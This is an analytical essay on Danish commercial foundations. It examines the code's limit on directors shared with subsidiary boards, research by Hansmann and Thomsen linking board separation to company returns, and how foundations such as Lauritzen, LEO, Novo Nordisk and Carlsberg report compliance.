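Parliament left the number of shared directors to the code, which boards are free to disagree with, so the Committee has to persuade them to limit it. In the comment to recommendation 2.3.5, the Committee argues that a foundation should, as part of engaged ownership, keep "a certain distance" from the boards of the subsidiaries that run the business. Without that distance, it argues, a foundation cannot separate persons and functions well enough to look after its interests as an owner and keep a check on the subsidiary's management.

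Owning a company and running it are separate functions. A foundation always keeps them formally separate, because it and the company are two legal persons, each with its own board. But if the same seven people sit on both boards, the same people perform both functions.

### The argument step by step

The comment and the 2012 report by Erhvervsfondsudvalget together give an argument with three premises:

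1. The foundation's board must look after the foundation's interests as owner of the company.
2. This includes judging the company's directors and, if necessary, replacing them.
3. People are poor judges of their own work.

The conclusion is that most of the people who judge the company's directors should not be company directors themselves.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the Act requires a foundation's directors to serve its interests and a controlling stake is usually its main asset. The second holds because the foundation's votes mean that nobody else can replace the company's board. Erhvervsfondsudvalget said the foundation's task was to be a critical owner. It warned that if a majority or "a considerable share" of the foundation's board also helps to run the subsidiary, the foundation's control may become difficult or illusory.

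Erhvervsfondsudvalget used the third premise to explain why a company executive should not count as independent until three years after leaving the job. Some matters that come before the foundation's board concern the consequences of decisions the executive helped to make. The committee gave a similar reason for the twelve-year limit, saying that by then the results of old strategic decisions have started to show and someone new may see them more clearly. Even an honest director who voted for an acquisition remembers the good reasons for it and may put a bad result down to luck.

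Taken strictly, the premises support a tougher rule. If people judge themselves poorly, no company director should help judge the company's board, and the Danish Shareholders' Association asked for a ban on any overlap. The case for a majority threshold also depends on boards deciding by majority vote. On a foundation board of seven, four directors who don't sit on the company's board can then reach an impartial decision even if the three shared directors vote to protect themselves.

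Parliament found this argument strong enough to legislate in one industry, savings banks. Some Danish savings banks are companies whose main shareholder is a foundation, and in 2011 Parliament barred such a bank's managers and employees from making up, or appointing, a majority of the foundation's board. Erhvervsfondsudvalget traced this rule to the same worry about illusory control, but it did not want more statutory rules on board composition for commercial foundations in general. Its report records named disagreements among its fifteen members on several related questions, such as how long a former executive should wait before counting as independent, but no dissent on the overlap recommendation.

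### Dismissing the company's chair

The chair of a brewery pushed through the purchase of a foreign competitor. The competitor has lost money for three years, and the chair now wants to spend more on it.

If the brewery and its foundation have the same seven directors, all seven approved the purchase. To remove the chair from the brewery's board, at least four of them must decide, as foundation directors, to use the foundation's votes against a colleague. The chair can normally vote on this too. The others know the facts well and could act within days. But concluding that the chair has failed would raise the question of why they approved the purchase and let the losses continue. They would also have to keep working with the former chair, who stays on the foundation's board until the term ends. If that board elects its own members, the former chair may vote on their reappointment.

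Directors sometimes turn on a failing chair, and letting one person take the blame can be convenient. They are much less likely to conclude that the whole board has failed and that most of them should leave.

Now suppose that only three of the foundation's seven directors, including the brewery's chair, sit on the brewery's board. The other four did not approve the purchase as brewery directors, so they have less to lose by admitting it was a mistake. They can ask the three to explain the losses, then use the foundation's votes to replace the chair, all three, or the brewery's whole board. However, they also know less about the brewery, and if the three vote together, all four must agree to outvote them.

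Employee representatives on the foundation's board could change this count. According to Erhvervsfondsudvalget, the Danish Business Authority thought they could help choose a subsidiary's management, because the choice concerns the foundation's business activities.

A wholly shared board can still supervise the brewery's chief executive, but nobody then supervises the board. Erhvervsfondsudvalget objected to full overlap because it can disable the division into two levels and the control that depends on it. The loss may go unnoticed for years if the company is doing well, but when a company's board is slow to see a problem, a second board may be the only body able to act in time.

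### A dividend or a factory

The second decision is whether the company should reinvest its profit or pay some of it to the foundation. Suppose the company has earned a billion kroner, and its executives want to spend all of it on a factory. A dividend of 400 million kroner would let the foundation pay for medical research.

On a wholly shared board, the seven people who back the factory as company directors also decide whether the foundation should press for a dividend, so all of them have already taken a position on the factory. The factory has drawings, a budget and executives who argue for it, while the researchers who might get the dividend money probably don't know that anyone is discussing it.

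Pay may also bias the decision. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that directors of foundations controlling listed companies receive about a third as much as directors of listed companies. At that ratio, a shared director would get three quarters of their combined fees from the company. An executive's bonus, unlike an ordinary fee, might depend on whether the company builds a factory. Erhvervsfondsudvalget nevertheless saw no problem with a subsidiary's executive sitting on the foundation's board while having a bonus scheme at the subsidiary.

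A mostly separate board can start by working out how much the foundation wants to spend on grants over the next few years, and then ask whether the factory is a better use of the money. The code recommends that the board consider its overall strategy and grant policy at least once a year, which would be a natural time to do this.

The separate directors may well choose the factory too, and the foundation's articles may give them reason to. Hansmann and Thomsen quote the articles of the Hempel Foundation, which they call typical. The foundation's first purpose is to secure the economic basis for the Hempel companies to continue and develop. It supports cultural, scientific and other causes out of its profits in so far as it has fulfilled that purpose. Under articles like these, a board that favours reinvestment may be doing what the founder asked.

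Directors who sit only on the foundation's board can also be biased, for example by favouring grants over the company's needs. A professor of medicine who joined the board to assess research applications might underestimate what a company has to spend to keep up with its competitors.

The argument for separation is weaker here than when the foundation is deciding whether to dismiss the chair, because the foundation is weighing two legitimate purposes, and people who know both the company and the grants may do that best. Separation matters most when the factory is a bad investment, because if every foundation director also sits on the company's board, the only people who can refuse the money have already backed the project.

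### Why the code allows some shared directors

Erhvervsfondsudvalget found that shared directors were common in 2012. They more often sat on the subsidiary's board than held an executive post there. Foundations' articles seldom required the overlap, so it was normally the foundation board's choice. The committee considered it useful for a foundation to elect some of its directors, or its chief executive, to a subsidiary's board, because such posts can give insight into the company.

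A shared director on the brewery's board might learn in March that a new production line is a year late. Without a shared director, the foundation might find out only when the brewery chooses to report it. The shared director can also tell the brewery's board that the foundation would accept low dividends for five years but would not accept a merger that would end its control. The brewery's executives then avoid spending months on a deal that their main shareholder will reject.

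Danish company law puts a duty of confidentiality on company directors, which limits what a shared director can tell the rest of the foundation's board. This could be awkward if the company has outside shareholders. The shared director may know something that the rest of the foundation's board does not, and may have to vote with that knowledge in mind.

A foundation could get much of the same benefit by giving the seat on the company's board to its chief executive instead of a director. This is a good argument for a stricter limit at large foundations. But many foundations have no chief executive, and their directors do the daily work themselves. Even at a foundation with a chief executive, the directors would depend on an employee's account of what happened at the company.

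Another argument for a mixed board is that outsiders are not always better directors. The members of Erhvervsfondsudvalget agreed that non-independent directors have at least as important a role as independent ones, and that a foundation's board works best with both. Independence is a separate test from the number of company posts, but the same reasoning applies to both. A board of only outsiders could judge the company's management impartially and still misunderstand the business.

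Finding enough directors is also a problem. The table shows how many different people a foundation and its company need if the two boards are the same size.

| Size of each board | All directors shared | As many shared as 2.3.5 permits | No shared directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

A small foundation would do most of the extra recruiting just to meet the limit. If the same three people make up both boards, following the recommendation means finding two more people, and removing the overlap entirely means finding only one more after that. The difficulty of filling two boards is therefore a better reason for a small foundation to depart from 2.3.5, and explain why, than for the code to set the limit at just under half rather than at zero.

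Two members of Erhvervsfondsudvalget, Sven Petersen and Tine Roed, wanted to exempt the smallest foundations from the whole code because of the administrative burden. Their exemption would have covered a foundation that, for two years in a row, stayed within at least two of three limits: assets of 7 million kroner, revenue of 14 million kroner and ten full-time employees. The other thirteen members thought much of the code was relevant to small foundations too, and that they had kept the code short enough for such foundations.

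### When the minority includes the chair

Three shared directors on a board of seven need only one more vote for a majority. If one of the three chairs the foundation, that vote may be easy to get. The chair calls and leads the meetings, and according to Erhvervsfondsudvalget, the chair, sometimes with the deputy, often handled the search for new directors without a formal procedure. Any of the other four directors may owe their seat to the chair and hope to keep it.

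The chair may also have the deciding vote in a tie. The law in force in 2012 gave the chair this vote unless the articles provided otherwise. On a board of eight, three shared directors would ordinarily need two more votes to reach a majority of five. If one of the three is a chair with the deciding vote, they need only one more, because the chair can break a four-to-four tie.

Counting posts also misses personal ties. Erhvervsfondsudvalget wrote that a foundation's directors should be independent of one another so that the board can check itself, and gave close friendship as an example of a tie that no list of criteria can fully capture. It also seems to have known that a minority of shared directors could be a problem, because it warned about "a considerable share" of them, but its proposed recommendation applies only to a majority.

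The best reply is that separate directors can act against a dominant chair if they want to. The code recommends that the board elect its chair for one year at a time, so four separate directors out of seven can choose one of themselves at the next election. On a wholly shared board, every possible chair is also a company director. The code also recommends a structured and transparent process for finding new directors, and suggests a nomination committee for boards that are large or elect their own members. Both reduce the chair's influence over who joins.

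This reply shows that the separate directors have the power to act, but they may not use it. In 2020 the lawyers Anders Hjulmand and Anker Laden-Andersen of HjulmandKaptain made a similar point about the code's general aims for board composition. They approved of the aims but thought achieving them often depended entirely on the sitting board's integrity. They suggested that each board explain publicly every year how it ensures its own renewal. A more direct remedy would be to recommend that the foundation's chair, whom the Act already bars from executive posts, also stay off the operating company's board.

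### Where separate directors get their information

In the brewery example, the four separate directors can outvote the three shared directors but may have to rely on them for information about the brewery. If the brewery's chair tells the foundation's board that the foreign purchase needs two more years, and the other two shared directors agree, the four have little evidence to dispute it and are judging the brewery's directors mainly on those directors' own account.

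This is probably the most serious practical objection to the recommendation, because following it does not by itself inform the separate directors. According to Erhvervsfondsudvalget, the Danish Business Authority advised foundation boards to use their rules of procedure to make sure they receive enough relevant information about the company. A foundation's board needs timely information from the company's executives to do its job. The Authority believed that few foundations had such rules at the time, and Erhvervsfondsudvalget proposed making them compulsory.

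The foundation's board can also get information from sources other than its shared directors. The code calls for regular contact with the foundation's auditor and for the necessary dialogue with the subsidiary's board, which includes directors with no seat at the foundation. The foundation could ask for the same monthly figures that the brewery's board receives, or pay an outside adviser to review the foreign purchase. A large foundation can also hire staff to follow its companies, but a small one may have only the annual accounts and whatever its shared directors choose to mention. Its separate directors then add less protection than one would expect from their number.

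Still, the four don't need to know as much as the brewery's board does, because they don't choose suppliers or set beer prices. They have to recognise that three years of losses need explaining and decide whether the explanation they get is good enough, much as shareholders do at other companies.

### Whether distance weakens ownership

Critics could also object to the idea of distance itself. An entrepreneur who owns a whole company usually sits on its board, often as chair, and nobody recommends that they keep their distance to be a better owner. A foundation that takes the entrepreneur's place might reasonably want its directors to be just as close to the business.

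The usual reply is that the entrepreneur has their own money at stake and the foundation's directors don't. Distance between the two boards is supposed to make up for part of this difference, but it can only remove a reason for going easy on the company, without giving anyone a new reason to care about the results.

Hansmann and Thomsen built an index of governance features meant to make a foundation's directors "virtual owners", who see the company's decisions roughly as its founder would. In their study of 110 Danish companies, higher scores were associated with better company performance. They suggest two explanations. The first, which is close to the Committee's argument, is that the foundation's board is less likely to fall under the influence of the company's managers. The second is that directors identify more strongly with their role as stand-ins for the founder. Although Thomsen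 had sat on Erhvervsfondsudvalget, he and Hansmann consider only the second explanation a promising account of why foundation-owned companies do so well. They add that their data cannot clearly separate the two.

If identity is what matters, the effect of shared directors is harder to predict. A director who spends most of their time on company business may come to think like a manager and lose sight of the founder's wider aims. But a director who never visits the company may find it hard to feel responsible for it. Sharing a minority of directors is a plausible compromise, since some know the company from the inside and the rest see it only as its owner. But the argument does not show that the best number is just under half, which is the most that the other directors can still outvote.

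The Committee does not claim that its limit suits every foundation. It advises each board to keep reconsidering its own model, and this advice is the strongest answer to critics who find the limit too rigid. The advice is less reassuring for a large foundation whose directors all sit on the operating company's board, because those directors would be deciding whether a more separate board should judge their work.

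## What research shows about separate boards and company performance

If distance helps a foundation's board supervise its company, companies whose foundations keep more distance should perform better on average. Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School tested this prediction in a 2013 working paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. They had revised it substantially by 2018 and published the study in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2021.

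Hansmann and Thomsen started from the puzzle that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others. Among large Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, for example, the average return on equity was 11.4% under foundation ownership, 11.3% under family ownership and 10.9% where many investors held the shares. Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with one another instead of comparing types of owner again.

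### How they measured distance

The 2018 version by Hansmann and Thomsen covers 110 Danish companies in which a foundation held more than half the votes, with about five years of data for each between 2003 and 2008. Each company had at least 50 employees, assets of 30 million kroner or sales of 40 million kroner in 2006. The sample excludes banks and other financial companies.

The main outcome was return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets. The average in the sample was 5%, equivalent to a profit of 50 million kroner on assets of a billion kroner.

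Each company received a score of 0 or 1 on six yes-or-no questions about its foundation. The table gives the average return on assets for each answer.

| Component | Scores 1 if | Return if 0 | Return if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | At most two foundation directors also sit on the company's board | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Private ownership | Others own part of the company, and their shares do not trade publicly | 4.9% | 5.3% |
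| Listed shares | Part of the company trades on the stock exchange | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Multiple companies | The foundation owns more than one company | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Physical separation | The foundation and the company have different addresses | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Charitable purpose | The foundation's articles state a general charitable purpose | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Hansmann and Thomsen expected each component to make a foundation's board view the company more as an outside owner would. For instance, a share price shows directors how investors value the company, and if the foundation owns a second company, they can compare the two. A charitable purpose gives them a use for the profits.

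The Foundation Governance Index is the sum of the six scores. Its maximum is 5, because a company cannot score for both private ownership and listed shares. All the scores count equally, which Hansmann and Thomsen admit is somewhat arbitrary. Companies with an index of 1 earned an average of 2.9% on their assets, and those with an index of 4 earned 9.7%.

### The study's threshold and the code's

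The board separation score depends on the number of shared directors, whereas recommendation 2.3.5 depends on the proportion of the foundation's directors who are shared. A foundation with nine directors, four of whom sit on the company's board, follows the code but scores 0 for board separation. A foundation with four directors, two of whom sit on the company's board, scores 1 but does not follow the code.

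The study and the code both allow two shared directors on foundation boards of five or six members, which includes the typical board in the sample (median five, mean six). The study's limit is looser than the code's for smaller boards and stricter for larger ones. The study also counts only seats on the company's board, while the code includes executive posts.

The 2.6-point gap in returns between companies with separate and less separate boards therefore does not measure what a foundation gains by following the code. A second breakdown comes closer to measuring that gain, because it sorts companies by the percentage of the foundation's board members who were company directors or executives.

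| Share of the foundation's board from the company | Share of observations | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| Over 75%, below 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Companies with an overlap of half or less earned about 6.3% on average, weighted by the number of observations, and the rest earned 4.0%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the companies with a small overlap. Without them, the average for an overlap of half or less falls to 4.2%, so the difference is weaker evidence for the code's majority threshold than it first appears.

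The figures therefore support having one or two shared directors more strongly than they support the code's limit. A board of seven with three shared directors follows the code, but it falls in a group of companies that earned 4.5%, hardly more than companies whose foundations shared every director. Companies with no shared directors had the lowest return in the table. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep a foundation's board informed while leaving it independent, which fits the Committee's reasons for allowing some overlap.

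However, the 9.4% figure comes from only roughly 17 companies and the 3.5% figure from about eight, so a few unusual companies could have moved either average a lot. Once Hansmann and Thomsen accounted for repeated observations of the same companies, the overall differences between the groups were only weakly significant, though the small-overlap group still stood out.

### Board separation by itself

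Simple averages can also mislead because foundations with separate boards differ in other ways. For example, they more often own listed companies, which were unusually profitable in the sample. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore used regressions, which estimate how returns vary with one characteristic while holding others constant.

After adjustment for company size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that so large an estimate would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. The difference is also large, given that the companies earned 5% on average.

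The result for board separation alone is less certain. Board separation was associated with a return 1.4 points higher when the other five components were combined into one score, and 1.3 points higher when all six were entered separately. Neither estimate is significant at the 5% level, though the first is significant at the 10% level. The first estimate's margin of error runs from slightly below zero to nearly three points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large benefit.

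Hansmann and Thomsen made a stronger claim about board separation in the 2013 version. They used stepwise regression, in which a program adds or removes variables according to their statistical significance, and found that board separation was clearly the most important component of the index, worth about two points of return on assets. This method tends to exaggerate the effects of the variables it keeps, because it selects those that happen to look strong in the sample. The 2018 version omits the claim and presents the index as a package whose parts are hard to tell apart, which seems a fairer reading of data from 110 very different companies.

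Hansmann and Thomsen chose the components of their index partly on the basis of the data. In 2013 they had at first included a seventh component, for foundations with their own chief executive, but they removed it when it did not help to predict returns. In the 2018 version they tested a similar measure separately and found that companies whose foundations had a full-time chief executive earned 2.8 points less, other things equal. The index would probably have looked like a weaker predictor of returns if they had counted having a chief executive as a form of distance, as they originally intended.

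In the 2013 version, Hansmann and Thomsen found only a small and statistically insignificant relationship between distance and returns among companies that a foundation owned completely. The relationship was much stronger in the larger half of the sample. Wholly owned companies made up 58% of the observations, so the evidence is weakest for the most common kind of foundation-owned company.

### Whether separation causes higher returns

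Good performance could lead to separate boards rather than result from them. A profitable company can list its shares more easily, and its foundation can afford its own office and more outside directors.

Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the foundations' structures were largely accidental. The structures often came from the founder's family and friendships, or from the wording of old articles. Foundation directors told the two researchers that few people had thought about how board structure might affect the company. The structures also changed very little during the study, while profits rose and fell.

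As a further test, they calculated the index for 1998, five years before their main data begin, for the 84 companies with enough information. Each additional point on the 1998 index went with returns about 1.3 points higher in 2003–2008. High returns in 1998 did not predict high returns later, and they went with a slightly lower index later. If high profits had led companies to adopt these structures, the profitable companies of 1998 should have ended up with a higher index.

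This is useful evidence against reverse causation, though it relies on a single year's profits. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that an average over several years might have produced a different result.

The test also cannot rule out a common cause. A founder who carefully planned a separate board may also have built a company with good managers and a strong market position. The company would then have had both a high index in 1998 and high profits a decade later, even if the separate board contributed nothing. The regressions adjust for size and industry but not for the quality of the founder's planning.

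Comparing each company with itself over time removes stable differences of this kind. When Hansmann and Thomsen did this, the estimated effect of an extra index point fell to 0.06 points of return, with a margin of error of about two points either way. They reject this model because it did not explain a significant part of the variation in returns. Few foundations changed their structure in those years, so there was also little data from which to estimate an effect. The near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence against an effect, but it means that all the evidence for one comes from comparisons between different companies.

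### Replacing the chief executive

The case for causation would be stronger if distant foundations also behaved differently. Hansmann and Thomsen checked whether companies controlled by distant foundations replaced their chief executives more often.

About 6.5% of the companies changed chief executive in a given year, which is low by international standards. Each extra index point multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6, which would raise a 6.5% chance to roughly 10%. The relationship was weaker at profitable companies, though this finding was significant only at the 10% level. It is consistent with distant boards acting faster on bad results.

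The data did not distinguish dismissals from retirements. The test also used the whole index, so it does not show that board separation in particular made the difference. The result is still consistent with the argument that people outside the company find it easier to remove a failing manager.

*The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies from 2003 to 2011. Executives and directors left foundation-owned companies less often. After a loss, foundation-owned companies were more likely to replace directors but not executives. This may be because a foundation elects the company's directors but has only indirect power over its executives. The study did not compare foundations with many and few shared directors, so it cannot show whether a separate board acts sooner.

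### Managerial distance and virtual owners

In 2013 Hansmann and Thomsen called their index a measure of "managerial distance", meaning how far a foundation's board is removed from the company's affairs and able to see the company's results clearly. At one extreme, the foundation and the company share an office and have the same directors, who simply declare which of the two they are acting for. At the other, the foundation has its own board, staff and premises, and perhaps oversees several companies.

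A distant board may avoid capture by the company's managers because the managers have fewer chances to lobby it and it can get information from other sources. Its members are also less exposed to the overconfidence and groupthink that can develop among people who run a company together.

Distance may also make directors identify more strongly with the founder and act as "virtual owners". Hansmann and Thomsen noticed that foundation directors often described their job as the one the founder set out in the articles.

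Hansmann and Thomsen favour the explanation based on identity because it could solve the puzzle they started with, which is why directors with no financial stake would work hard enough for their companies to match those whose owners keep the profits. Identifying with the founder could motivate them. Avoiding capture can explain why a distant board supervises better than a close one, but not why its directors would work that hard.

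This reasoning has a gap, which the 2013 version acknowledges. Some other factor, such as freedom from the stock market's short-term demands, might help all foundation-owned companies equally. Capture could then explain the differences among them, and identity would not be needed as an explanation.

One result suggests that attachment to the founder matters. Companies with a member of the founding family on the foundation's board had a return on assets about 2.5 percentage points higher than those without one, after adjusting for the index and other characteristics. This may be because family members care more about the founder's company, or because they know it better.

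### The savings banks

Hansmann and Thomsen contrast their sample with Denmark's foundation-owned savings banks. A 1988 law let savings banks, which had been cooperatives, become listed companies. Each bank that converted put its assets into a foundation, which set up a company to run the bank, sold a minority of the shares and kept control. Of the 17 banks that converted after 1988, only 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision.

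Until 2011, the law required more than half of the foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, and the bank's chair had to be one of them. The 2011 limit on bank managers and employees reversed this rule. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, Parliament acted in response to the bank failures and after seeing early results from their research.

The banks are a striking example of what can happen when supervisors and supervised are mostly the same people, but their survival rate is weaker evidence about overlap than it appears. The law imposed the same arrangement on all of them, so there were no foundation-owned savings banks with separate boards for comparison. Hansmann and Thomsen also do not distinguish banks that failed from any that merged, or give a survival rate for similar banks with different owners.

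Unlike the industrial companies, the banks also had no successful founder, and Hansmann and Thomsen describe the banks' earlier performance as mediocre. Hansmann and Thomsen use this to support the identity interpretation, because the directors had no admired founder to identify with. But every bank had shared directors and lacked such a founder, so the banks' failures cannot show how much each factor contributed.

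### Later studies

Thomsen and Kavadis, in *Enterprise Foundations* (2022), called the research on foundation ownership "limited, but growing". Most of the newer research compares foundation-owned companies with others. When Kaya and Thomsen (2023) reviewed what was known about company insiders on foundation boards, they cited only Hansmann and Thomsen's study.

Kaya and Thomsen's working paper, which they describe as unfinished, examines the boards of 137 listed foundation-owned companies around the world. Compared with similar companies, these had fewer former chief executives on their boards and were less likely to have one person as both chair and chief executive. They also had fewer independent directors, which Kaya and Thomsen had expected because foundations often place their own people on the company's board. A company's board can thus become more independent of its managers by taking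 more directors from the foundation, even if this increases the overlap that the code tries to limit.

The most recent large study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), uses data on listed companies from 2001 to 2020. It found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as similar companies controlled by families or investors. It also compared foundation-owned companies with each other by industry, by the foundation's purpose and by whether the company was listed, but not by the number of shared directors.

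One of these comparisons conflicts with the 2018 index, which counts a stock exchange listing as a good sign. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones, and they suggest that outside shareholders may press for short-term earnings. The two samples differ, and the listing component had almost no relationship with returns in the 2018 regressions after controlling for the other five components. But the conflict is another reason not to treat a high index score as a recipe for good governance.

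Thomsen and his colleagues in Copenhagen did much of this research, with funding from several large industrial foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the work, particularly the finding that foundation-owned companies perform well. The finding about shared directors is less flattering to foundations, since most foundations in the sample shared more than half their directors with the company.

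The 2018 study would be hard to repeat on newer data. Hansmann and Thomsen relied on foundations having ended up with their structures more or less by accident, and they predicted that later structures would be less accidental. Since 2014, every board has had to consider the overlap recommendation each year. If companies with separate boards do better today, the reason may be that conscientious boards are more likely both to follow the code and to supervise their companies well.

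### Profit is only part of a foundation's purpose

Even as a measure of business success, return on assets has a weakness, because it can fall when a company makes a worthwhile investment. Suppose a company has assets of a billion kroner and earns 100 million a year, a return of 10%. It could spend another 500 million on a factory that earns 35 million a year, a return of 7%. Total profit would rise to 135 million, but the return on assets would fall to 9%. If the company can raise the money at 4%, the factory is worth building, yet it would make the company look worse in a study like this one. Hansmann and Thomsen raise a similar concern about earlier comparisons of profitability, because foundation-owned companies may invest only in their best opportunities when capital is short.

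The larger limitation is that the study does not measure how well a foundation serves its charitable purpose. A foundation could own a very profitable company and give little away, or support causes that its founder would not have chosen. The charity component is based only on the foundation's articles. Foundations that support a single field, such as biomedical research, also score 0 on it, even though they may be more committed to charity than a foundation with a vague general purpose.

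Some research looks beyond profit. In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored about 8 percentage points higher than other companies on ratings of environmental, social and governance performance. But the study again compares types of owner, and the ratings measure how the company behaves, not how faithfully the foundation pursues its purpose.

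A more direct test would compare foundations that share many directors with their companies to foundations that share few. It would measure how they divide profits between the company and grants, and how closely the grants follow the foundations' articles.

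## How foundations comply, and when they explain instead

Most foundations in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample shared more than half of their directors with the company during the years studied. Recent statements from five foundations show less overlap at the main operating company, and four of the five report that they follow recommendation 2.3.5. One of the four is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose chair has also chaired the drugmaker Novo Nordisk since November 2025.

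### The 2017 survey

For its 2017 survey *Undersøgelse om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) sent questions about boards to 186 commercial foundations. It got at least partial answers from 172, about 13% of all commercial foundations at the time. Of these, 56% ran their business directly and had no subsidiaries, so they had no shared directors to count under recommendation 2.3.5. Another 33% were pure holding foundations, which do business only through companies they control, and 11% did both.

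Each foundation also reported how many of its directors were independent, using criteria based on the code. The survey does not give the figures in the last column, but they can be worked out from its tables.

| Type of foundation | No independent directors | More than half independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure holding foundation | 16% | 49% |
| Runs its business directly | 11% | 60% |
| Both | 16% | 37% |
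| All | 14% | 54% |

The share of foundations with no independent directors had been 16% in 2012, so little had changed. The differences between types of foundation are small in absolute terms. Nine of the 55 pure holding foundations had no independent director, compared with 11 of the 96 that ran a business directly.

None of this measures compliance with 2.3.5, because independence is a separate test. The survey relied on the foundations' own assessments of their directors.

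The smallest foundations are also underrepresented. Those with less than 2 million kroner in equity made up 31% of all commercial foundations but only 7% of the sample.

### What five foundations report

The best evidence on shared directors is in the foundations' own yearly statements. The table uses Lauritzen Fonden's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2023, LEO Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* for 2025, Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025, and the Human Act and Carlsberg statements discussed earlier.

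| Foundation | Directors counted | Shared directors | Answer on 2.3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauritzen Fonden | 5 | 0 | Follows |
| LEO Foundation | 7 | 1 | Follows, using the holding-company exception |
| Human Act Foundation | 5 | 2 | Follows |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 10 | 3 reported, apparently 4 | Follows |
| Carlsberg Foundation | 5 | 2 at the brewer, 5 at six smaller companies | Does not fully follow |

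Five foundations are too few to estimate how many other foundations follow the recommendation. These five are also unusually easy to check because they all publish their statements online, while 54% of foundations in the 2017 survey had no website.

Lauritzen Fonden goes further than the code recommends, since none of its directors holds a post in a subsidiary. The chairs of the subsidiaries' boards brief the foundation four times a year, and the foundation's chief executive keeps in regular contact with the subsidiaries' managers. This is a practical way for separate directors to stay informed, although much of their information comes from the people they are supposed to judge.

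Lauritzen Fonden also shows that the number of shared directors is a poor measure of independence. Only one of the foundation's five directors is independent. Two are descendants of the founders, and the other two have served for more than twelve years.

LEO Foundation owns the drugmaker LEO Pharma through a wholly owned holding company. The seven directors it counts also sit on the holding company's board, so they would all count as shared without the exception. Only one of them sits on LEO Pharma's board. The exception seems reasonable here, because the other six don't help run the drugmaker and can judge its board from outside.

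LEO Foundation leaves employee representatives out of its count, while Novo Nordisk Foundation includes them. The code's wording does not make clear which method is right, and whether Novo Nordisk Foundation meets the limit may depend on the method used.

The Carlsberg Foundation is the only one of the five that reports departing from the recommendation, and it does so because of its smaller companies, not the brewer. Someone who checked only whether each foundation "complies" might conclude that Carlsberg had the most worrying overlap, and would have no reason to look more closely at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where the overlap includes the chair of its largest company.

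### Good and bad explanations

A foundation that departs from the overlap recommendation might explain that its articles require shared directors, that its companies are too small to justify separate boards, or that its board wants to be more involved as an owner than the code advises.

Lauritzen Fonden and Novo Nordisk Foundation explain in their statements why they depart from other recommendations. These explanations must cover the same two points, why the board chose differently and what it does instead, so they show what boards write in practice.

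| Departure | Why | What the foundation does instead | Answers both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation: one-year terms | It helps coordinate succession across the group's boards | It does not intend to replace everyone each year, and employee representatives serve four years | Yes |
| Lauritzen Fonden: no fixed terms | The board follows the foundation's articles | Directors normally serve until 75 | Yes |
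| Lauritzen Fonden: too few independent directors | Two are founders' descendants, and two have served over twelve years | The board continuously reviews its composition | Barely |
| Lauritzen Fonden: no disclosure of directors' shareholdings | It has no practice of disclosing them | Directors follow insider-trading rules | No |

The last explanation is circular, because having no practice of disclosure is itself the departure from the recommendation. The alternative, which lets Lauritzen Fonden's directors trade shares in the listed ferry company DFDS only during set periods, limits insider trading but does not disclose which directors own shares.

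Lauritzen Fonden explains why four directors fail the independence test, but not why it prefers to have them. A better explanation might have been that the founders' descendants help keep the foundation true to its purpose. Its promise to keep reviewing the board's composition is also hard to check, because it has no date or target. The foundation reports that the number of independent directors fell from two to one in December 2022, and it could have stated when it expected to have two again.

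A foundation's articles are a stronger reason for not complying, since its board has to obey them. But the board can ask the Foundation Authority for permission to change the articles, so a board that relies on them indefinitely should explain why it has not asked. That explanation would matter even more for shared directors, because a board could otherwise use an old clause to justify an overlap that its members would want anyway.

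The Novo Nordisk Foundation's explanation is the best of the four because the reason is specific and readers can see what happens instead. The foundation gave much the same reason in its March 2022 statement, which is reasonable because the arrangement has not changed.

However, one-year terms make directors depend more on whoever controls nominations. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the chair also heads the committee that nominates directors. This became more important when the foundation's chair also became chair of Novo Nordisk.

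### How the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of the investment company Novo Holdings, which holds controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who has chaired the foundation since 2018, was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and also chaired Novo Holdings until November 2025.

Novo Nordisk had grown quickly on sales of its obesity drug Wegovy, but by 2025 it was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. That May, the company announced that its chief executive would leave and that Sørensen would join its board, at first as an observer. Sørensen pushed over the summer for a faster choice of successor, according to the Reuters report *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (Gronholt-Pedersen et al., 2025). He later criticised Novo Nordisk's board for reacting too slowly to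 the company's decline in the United States. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August.

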